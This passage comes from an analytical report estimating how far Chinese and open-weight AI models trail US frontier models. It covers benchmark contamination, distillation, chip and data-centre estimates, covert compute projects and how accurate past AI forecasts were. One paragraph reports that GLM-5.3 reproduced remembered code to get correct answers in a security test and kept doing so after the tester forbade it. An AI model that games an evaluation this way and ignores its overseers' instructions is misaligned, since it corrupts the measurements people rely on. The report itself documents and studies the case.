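| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January, overall | 4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
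| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, overall | 4.4–5.3, or 6.1 by trend |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

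The two CAISI results do not show that the lag shrank by two months. The May evaluation included an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek did badly, and the July results did not include one. On CAISI's private software test, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the difference was within the margin of error.

The choice of tests can matter even more. Artificial Analysis runs a popular index that leans towards coding and office work. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 and GPT-5.5 scored 60. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, converts the same index to months and puts DeepSeek V4 Pro only 2.2 months behind, level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. CAISI's estimate for the same model was nearly four times as long.

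Analysts also disagree about whether the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. CAISI's May chart showed it widening, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out that it had held fairly steady on the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. After Kimi K3 came out, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, he wrote that the model had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months. On the evidence in the table, his claim that China had caught up goes too far, because even the Artificial Analysis index put Kimi K3 more than a month behind, and the ECI put it more than four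 months behind.

### Contamination, and private tests

A model trained on a benchmark's questions may remember the answers. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, studied this in GLM-5.3 by planting flaws in open-source code and asking the model to find them. A model that remembers the original code can look for what has changed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that remembered code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it provided an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it.

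Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too. Contamination inflates everyone's scores, so it distorts the estimated lag only when it inflates one side's more than the other's. The standard check is to compare scores on public tests with scores on held-out tests, whose questions developers have not seen.

A study of 17 benchmarks made this comparison soon after DeepSeek V4 Pro's release. For each benchmark, it measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first to pass several thresholds that the open-weight DeepSeek R1 passed on 20 January 2025, so the study recorded a lag of 4.3 months for each. From about 110 such measurements, it estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8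 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones.

The study suggests that developers of open-weight models leave test questions in their training data or train for particular tests. But its public and private benchmarks were different tests, and all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so the results could also mean that open-weight models are weaker at reasoning, whether or not the questions are public.

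Several other biases could make the gap on private benchmarks look longer than it is. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark. Companies that host open-weight models for private testing sometimes run them badly. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gave closed models more chances of a lucky early score. The study found a similar trend over time on public and private benchmarks, so public benchmarks are still useful for tracking change even if they understate the gap.

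CAISI's software tests show how hard it is to identify contamination from scores alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, and 16 points behind on PortBench, CAISI's private one. The wider gap on PortBench suggests contamination, but DeepSeek also scored slightly above the smaller GPT-5.4 mini on both tests. If only DeepSeek had memorised the public answers, it should have fallen behind GPT-5.4 mini on PortBench. Either GPT-5.4 mini also had an unfair advantage on the public test, or PortBench is better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

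### Benchmarks chosen by the developer

Even without contamination, a developer can give a misleading picture of its model by reporting only the tests on which it does well. In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro was further behind on tests that DeepSeek had left out.

Moonshot published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But scaling01 counted 24 tests of vision or agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) among the 35, and found no hacking tests and little serious mathematics. When Epoch ran Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

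Using an independent index replaces the developer's choices with those of the index's maker. Before Epoch's results were available, scaling01 used Kimi K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index to predict an ECI of 158.3. A preliminary calculation from the model's results on the ECI benchmarks gave 155.5. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, that difference corresponds to more than two months of lag.

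### Distillation

Followers can also improve by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. AP's *Chinese AI Model Takes U.S. by Surprise* (2026) reports that American politicians and OpenAI have made similar accusations against Chinese developers, and that Beijing calls these accusations groundless.

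Skills that a model gained by distillation are real, and a test can measure them correctly. But it is a mistake to assume that the follower has also caught up in skills the test doesn't cover. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) suggests that Kimi K3's poor results in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. This is weak evidence, because a company that concentrated on coding and office work would get much the same pattern. In thezvi's view, distillation from Claude was clearly part of the explanation for Kimi K3, but nowhere near all of it.

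Distillation also makes a lag harder to project. According to scaling01, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some point between August and October 2025, despite American developers' advantage in computing power. He lists distillation as one possible reason, along with followers already knowing which direction works and possibly training for the most visible tests. If distillation matters a great deal, followers' pace depends on which models the leader releases, because they can only distill models they have access to. A leader that kept its best models in-house might slow its rivals, and an observer who extended the followers' old trend would then overestimate their capabilities.

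### Uneven skills

A single score hides large differences between skills, even within one subject. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to vetted organisations, according to The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding and confirming security flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. But on ExploitBench, which tests turning known flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

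A benchmark's scoring rule also matters. ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress towards an attack. In UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on it, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. The institutes cautioned that their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability was less certain than those for other models because it came from this one benchmark.

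When Anthropic ran ExploitBench itself, it counted only complete attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56. Mythos Preview dates from April and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so this one test would suggest a lag of about four months. Epoch's broader hacking index put the lag at six to seven months.

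Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in late October 2026, is even more uneven. Moonshot's results appear in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, ITHome's Chinese news report on the release of the weights.

| Benchmark | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (computer tasks) | 65.7% | 58.2% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing tasks) | 38.1% | 68.1% |
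| HLE-Diamond (expert questions in many subjects) | 39.4% | 65.8% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | 74.7% | 100% |

Depending on which row they looked at, an analyst could conclude that Moonshot had overtaken OpenAI or was far behind it. A separate ranking, based on more than 17,500 sessions with real users, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall. The lag in the relevant skill is more useful than any overall figure to someone worried about a particular danger.

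### Test budgets and settings

Models usually do better when they can work longer, so a score depends partly on how much computing the tester allows. Testers measure this in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allowed one million tokens for each PortBench task, fully counting the tokens a model wrote and discounting those it read. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it six and seven times.

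Comparing models at equal token budgets ignores differences in price. UK AISI calculated that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. If repeated attempts improve the odds of success, such a comparison understates what the cheaper model can do for a user with a fixed amount to spend.

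Scores published at maximum effort have the opposite problem. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 at its highest setting, and thezvi noted that it typically used many more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) still measured a lower cost per task for Kimi K3 ($0.94) than for GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04).

Smaller testing choices can shift results by several points. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. Its ExploitBench score was 21% in CAISI's assessment and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. UK AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open-weight models because it did not tune the tests to get the best out of them.

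### Whether CAISI's results can be trusted

CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro relies heavily on tests that outsiders cannot repeat. DeepSeek fell furthest behind on the abstract reasoning test, whose questions few people have seen; on PortBench, which is private; and on a hacking test that CAISI built. CAISI gave these three benchmarks half of the total weight in its nine-benchmark evaluation. It also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks.

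CAISI also has a stake in the answer. The Decoder thought the centre probably had a political agenda. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited its Kimi K3 results as proof that the United States still leads.

CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop tests that favoured DeepSeek after seeing the results. It ran the model on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a well-known science benchmark to check its set-up. It also published findings favourable to Chinese developers. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and none of the publicly available attacks CAISI tried could hijack GLM-5.2.

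These precautions rule out some kinds of bias, but a tester who commits to a set of benchmarks in advance can still choose subjects in which the rival is likely to be weak. Results that do not depend on CAISI are better evidence for its estimate. The 17-benchmark study found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests, and only one of those, the abstract reasoning test, was also in CAISI's evaluation. UK AISI, using its own tasks, matched GLM-5.2's specific hacking skills to the same American model that CAISI did, though the two institutes work together. CAISI's estimate of eight months is plausible and at the high end of the range. Its dependence on private tests is also its main advantage over estimates that use only public ones.

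CAISI's freedom to publish is also in dispute. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. Its 2026 evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contained no such results. In August 2026, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) wrote to Lutnick to ask why. They cited press reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing some model assessments and had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. They also noted that CAISI had lost two leaders in four months. Collin Burns was out within four days of starting in April, and Chris Fall resigned in July.

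The letter comes from the administration's political opponents and relies on news reports for these claims. But if officials do hold back some assessments, the ones CAISI publishes are a selected sample, like the scores of a developer that reports only its best results. To interpret the published lags, outsiders would need to know which kind of report officials tend to suppress. Withholding reports of a small gap would make the published lags too long, while withholding reports that might alarm the public about American models would have little effect on them.

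### Release dates and finished models

All of these methods compare released models and date them by their release. If developers finish models some time before they release them, the lag between their actual capabilities is:

*true lag = measured lag + leader's disclosure delay − follower's disclosure delay*

If the measured lag is six months, but the leader holds its models back for five months and the follower for one, the true lag is ten months. If the delays are reversed, the true lag is two months. If both developers hold their models back for the same length of time, the measured lag is correct, although both have better models than the public scores show. According to scaling01, American developers' longer safety testing may add about a month to their lead. scaling01 also thinks that Kimi K3 looked so close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger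 models.

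## Chips, power, publications and leaks as indicators of unreleased work

Benchmarks measure only models that outsiders can run. To learn about unreleased models, observers look at the resources needed to build them, such as chips and power, and at what people say, publish or leak about them.

### Counting chips

Only a few companies make the specialised chips that train frontier models, so analysts usually start with chip sales. They convert different chips to H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

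That figure leaves out smuggled chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many have arrived illegally. One method added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted that total for false reports and undetected smuggling. The other method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and a combined estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

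The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI's median guess was that journalists and authorities had detected about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives a 90% range of 10–80% in the main text but 10–60% in a footnote. If every allegation were true, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 at an 80% detection rate and 3 million at 10%. Averaging the two methods also narrowed the final range, which is justified only if their errors are independent.

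Customs records provide another check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the mismatch, but the records do not prove it.

Chinese developers also rent chips in data centres abroad. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates in *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's total computing power in November 2026, and a third of the computing power China could use to train the most advanced models. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third, but it has since built a new model of Chinese computing power, so the drop does not show that Chinese companies are renting less. ChinaTalk had to infer who was renting at the main sites, which are in the Malaysian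 state of Johor.

Two ChinaTalk analysts separately estimated China's total computing power and compared results only after both had finished. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one added up purchases, smuggling, domestic production and rentals, and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The other, in ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, started from the work that Chinese AI systems do and also got 2.8 million.

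This agreement offers limited reassurance because the demand-side estimate depends on an assumption about how many chips are in use. The analyst calculated that China's workloads needed at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of all installed chips were working at any moment. The analyst considered 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

### From cooling equipment to a training run

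Satellite images can show where some AI chips are. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find data centres through news reports, permits and satellite images. They look for large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. Their database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

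Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans, and then calculates:

*computing power supply = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of how the rest of the estimate works. The figures come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report on Epoch's study.

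1. Four buildings have dense cooling equipment, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts (MW).
2. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by the share of racks reportedly in use in the district, about 76%. That reduces 286 MW to 217 MW, almost exactly Epoch's figure of 216 MW for the four buildings.
3. Three of the buildings were running by August 2026, with 170 MW between them. Epoch AI judged this partly from coloured streaks in the images, which moving fans produce.
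4. From Huawei's chip sales and the usual delay before installation, Epoch AI infers that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
5. A 910C has about 76% of an H100's performance, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, which can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second.

A training run that used the whole site for 100 days, at 40% of its maximum speed, would then perform:

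*1.6 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations*

The run's length and speed are assumptions for illustration. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which gives a range of 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents even if it has identified the chips correctly. With that range of chips running at 30% to 50% of their maximum speed, the training run would use between 3 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations. These operation counts assume 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would roughly halve them.

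The substation at Horinger can supply 304 MW and the backup generators 230 MW, which both roughly agree with the cooling estimate. But all three figures indicate how much equipment the site could support, not how many racks are full.

Power is also a poor measure of computing capacity when chips differ. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had about 946 MW in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its computing capacity, because Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much work for the same electricity.

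Epoch AI's cooling estimates have usually been accurate where it could check them. Its estimate of 210.5 MW for a Google site in Omaha almost exactly matched a permit. But its first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin was an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts (GW), because researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch also cannot yet measure standard Amazon buildings, which have no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

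Satellite images can expose exaggeration too. xAI presented Colossus 2 as a 1 GW site, but in January 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Khrushchev's exaggerated claims about Soviet missiles took longer to expose because American analysts had no such pictures.

### Why computing power does not determine capability

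A shortage of chips limits what a developer can do, as analysts once assumed a shortage of uranium ore would limit the Soviet bomb project. But a bomb needs a fairly fixed amount of fissile material, while the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls as methods improve, so a limit on capability calculated from a rival's chips this year may be too low next year.

Estimates for the United States and China show that chip counts can be a poor guide to capability. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China. Yet the institute puts Chinese models only about 6.5 months behind. Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026) reports the institute's calculation that the gap in computing power would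 put them about 13 months behind if Chinese developers did not distil American models, so an analyst who relied on chips alone would have estimated a lag twice as long.

Developers can also use the same chips to train models or to serve customers. ChinaTalk's minimum estimate of Chinese demand is 558,000 H100-equivalents, of which about 431,000 serve users and 128,000 train models. A company that moved chips from serving customers to research could speed up its secret work without changing anything a satellite can see. Outsiders often do not know whose work a data centre is doing, because AI companies rent space from cloud providers under secret agreements.

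### What missing papers reveal

In the economists' disclosure models, silence often suggests that a developer has little to show. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov instead took silence as a sign of secret work.

Two years earlier, Flerov and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts that Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer contained papers on nuclear topics. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that their governments had classified the research. He wrote to Stalin, urging the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

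Flerov was right, but his letter may have had little effect. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, Kurchatov had not replied to an earlier letter, and it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw this one. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet spies had also reported the British and American efforts shortly after June 1941.

A general decline in publishing would have been weak evidence of a bomb project. Time's *Hush Hushed* (1942) reported that American technical journals were up to 50% thinner, and that nearly three out of four physicists were working on military problems of all kinds. Flerov had stronger evidence because papers on a whole subject had stopped appearing, and he knew the subject well enough to expect more. Even so, the missing papers suggested only that a project existed, not how close it was to a bomb.

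AI companies have not stopped publishing in the same way. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding had fallen by 14% since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the number of industry papers at five AI conferences had declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Since 2018, industry papers have also documented their methods more fully than academic papers.

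These averages could hide a sharper change at the few companies with the best models. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* suggests that the papers companies still publish may be essentially academic research. If so, companies may have stopped publishing their most commercially useful work, and a count of papers would understate the loss.

An observer learns little from a missing paper if a laboratory rarely publishes its best methods. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that the laboratory has found a much better way to train models. If it normally publishes 90% of such discoveries, the absence of a paper should reduce that estimate to about 4%, but if it publishes only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 28%. The nearest equivalent to Flerov's evidence would be a research group that had published steadily on one topic and suddenly stopped, while colleagues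 in other fields kept publishing.

### Job adverts, leaks and traces in released models

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and only 20% expected public release. But participants also thought commercial pressure, leaks and a habit of boasting would spread news of these models.

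Companies sometimes reveal their plans when they recruit. The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia* reports that DeepSeek advertised for a data-centre engineer and a delivery manager in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The duties included maintaining AI servers and bringing new facilities online. Outsiders can learn from such adverts where a company is building, but little about the models it will train there.

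Leaks can contain more detail, but they are harder to check. A leaked transcript of remarks by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, covers the company's computing resources and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared several of the transcript's technical claims with public disclosures and supply-chain data. Checking them is sensible because the transcript includes questions from investors, and a founder has reason to impress investors.

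Officials also leak selectively. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew. Reuters reported that the model might come out the following week, but DeepSeek did not release V4 Pro until April.

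A released model can contain evidence of how its developer trained it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. But the official who spoke to Reuters expected DeepSeek to remove such signs, so a model without them could still have been trained on banned chips. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, found no public sign of the training chips for more than 40% of its 4,000 most downloaded models.

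Developers also test unreleased models under false names on public sites where users compare answers. In May 2024 a model called "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" appeared on one such site, Chatbot Arena. About a week later OpenAI announced GPT-4o, and one of its researchers confirmed that the company had been testing a version there. The test gave users only a few days' warning of the new model.

Bets on release dates are easier to misread. Employees who know a date could profit from it on a prediction market, but outsiders see only an anonymous account that keeps winning. If 1,000 accounts each made ten bets at even odds, at least one would probably win all ten by luck.

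These examples do not show how often such signs mislead. To measure this, an analyst would need to record every rumour as it appeared and later check which were true. For its smuggling estimate, Epoch AI assumed that about 80% of what indictments and journalists reported was accurate, with a 90% range of 61–94%, but this was a judgement rather than a measured success rate.

### Searching for a hidden project

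Researchers studying possible AI treaties have asked whether a government could hide a large computing project altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how facilities become harder to detect as they get smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment, unusual on a building of this size |
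| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers can find most facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. That conclusion rests on a single study, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in satellite images and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owner is actively hiding it, though they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

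Chip records do not set a much tighter limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data with 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips traced to the companies that own them. They think analysts could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists inspections, infrared images and the records of data-centre equipment suppliers as further sources of evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds spies, whistleblowers and surveillance of power grids. It estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, but notes that a government might generate that much power covertly, since reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

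*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that the hands-on maintenance large training runs need would be extremely difficult under the sea. It would be easier to hide a data center in an ordinary industrial building, because deliveries and staff attract no attention there.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate what size of facility observers could find, but not the probability of finding it or how long the search would take. The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know the secret and how likely each is to talk. If each person has a 0.1% chance of exposing a project in any month, a project with 500 people has a 39% chance of exposure each month and stays secret for about two and a half months on average. A project with 50 people stays secret for about 20 months on average.

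But there is no standard leak rate to put into such a calculation. Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme, had roughly 50,000 employees, yet its scale stayed hidden for about 16 years. That suggests each employee's monthly chance of making a decisive leak was closer to one in several million, thousands of times lower than in the example. People in a commercial laboratory may talk much more freely than Biopreparat's employees did.

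The studies of hidden facilities also assume that the secret is the computing power. A company that wants to hide only a model can train it in a publicly known data centre. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's unreleased models from METR's assessment. Satellite images could have shown that the company had the chips to train new models, but not that it had finished three.

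## How accurate forecasts are when results are public

Several organisations have collected forecasts of AI progress and later checked them against public results. Their records show how large forecasting errors are even when rivals hide nothing, so if a rival's capabilities cause a surprise no larger than those errors, that is poor evidence that secrecy was the cause.

### The 2022 tournament

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting competition held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on threats such as AI, climate change and nuclear war, and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of short-term predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

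| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four questions, though one burst of progress in language models could have caused all four errors. Both groups were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually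 captured.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

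Secrecy explains little of the error in the olympiad forecasts, because in 2022 nobody had built the systems that reached gold-medal standard three years later. Wohlstetter found something similar in American forecasts of Soviet missiles, where the errors came mainly from launchers that the Soviets had not yet started to build.

### The expert panel

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year series of surveys. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public about AI in science between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts came from computer science, industry, economics and policy research.

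*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. That happened in November 2026, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

The timing would have surprised most of the panel, even though a solution is consistent with a 60% forecast. An expert who spread that 60% evenly over the years to 2040 would have given only about a 5% chance of a solution by November 2026.

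Most of the panel's long-range questions are still open, and public results cannot settle all of them. In one question, participants predicted other people's later judgements rather than the outcome. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had to correct how it reported the answers.

### AI Digest's forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* counts 421 respondents. They were an unusual group. Almost three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*

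| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

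These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, perhaps because they looked only a year ahead and came from people who already expected fast progress. Some respondents also gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges did, so these respondents judged their own uncertainty fairly well.

The largest benchmark error, on Cybench, came partly from expecting too much secrecy. Epoch AI found that many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of more scrutiny. Respondents made a similar mistake about OpenAI's rating of the risk that its models could help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. They gave a 30% chance that the rating would rise from medium to high, and it did.

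Their worst forecast was of revenue. The median respondent expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December, $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. But most of the error came from underestimating growth. Even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected revenue to triple, at the high end of the growth rates that respondents mentioned, would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

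AI Digest ran another survey for 2026 with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey questions are about the end of the year, so they do not have final answers yet.

### Forecasting scores with a formula

Analysts can also extend past scores mathematically. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of doing so. Each starts from either a model's release date or the amount of computing used to train it. The two simplest methods convert that input, *x*, directly into a benchmark score, *y*:

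*y = σ(ax + b)*

The analyst chooses *a* and *b* to fit the record-setting models so far. The S-shaped logistic function, *σ*, keeps scores between 0 and 100%, so an improvement that raises a score of 50% to 73% would raise a score of 90% only to 96%.

The other four methods first predict a measure of general capability, *z*, and then convert it into a score:

*z = cx + d*

*y = σ(ez + f)*

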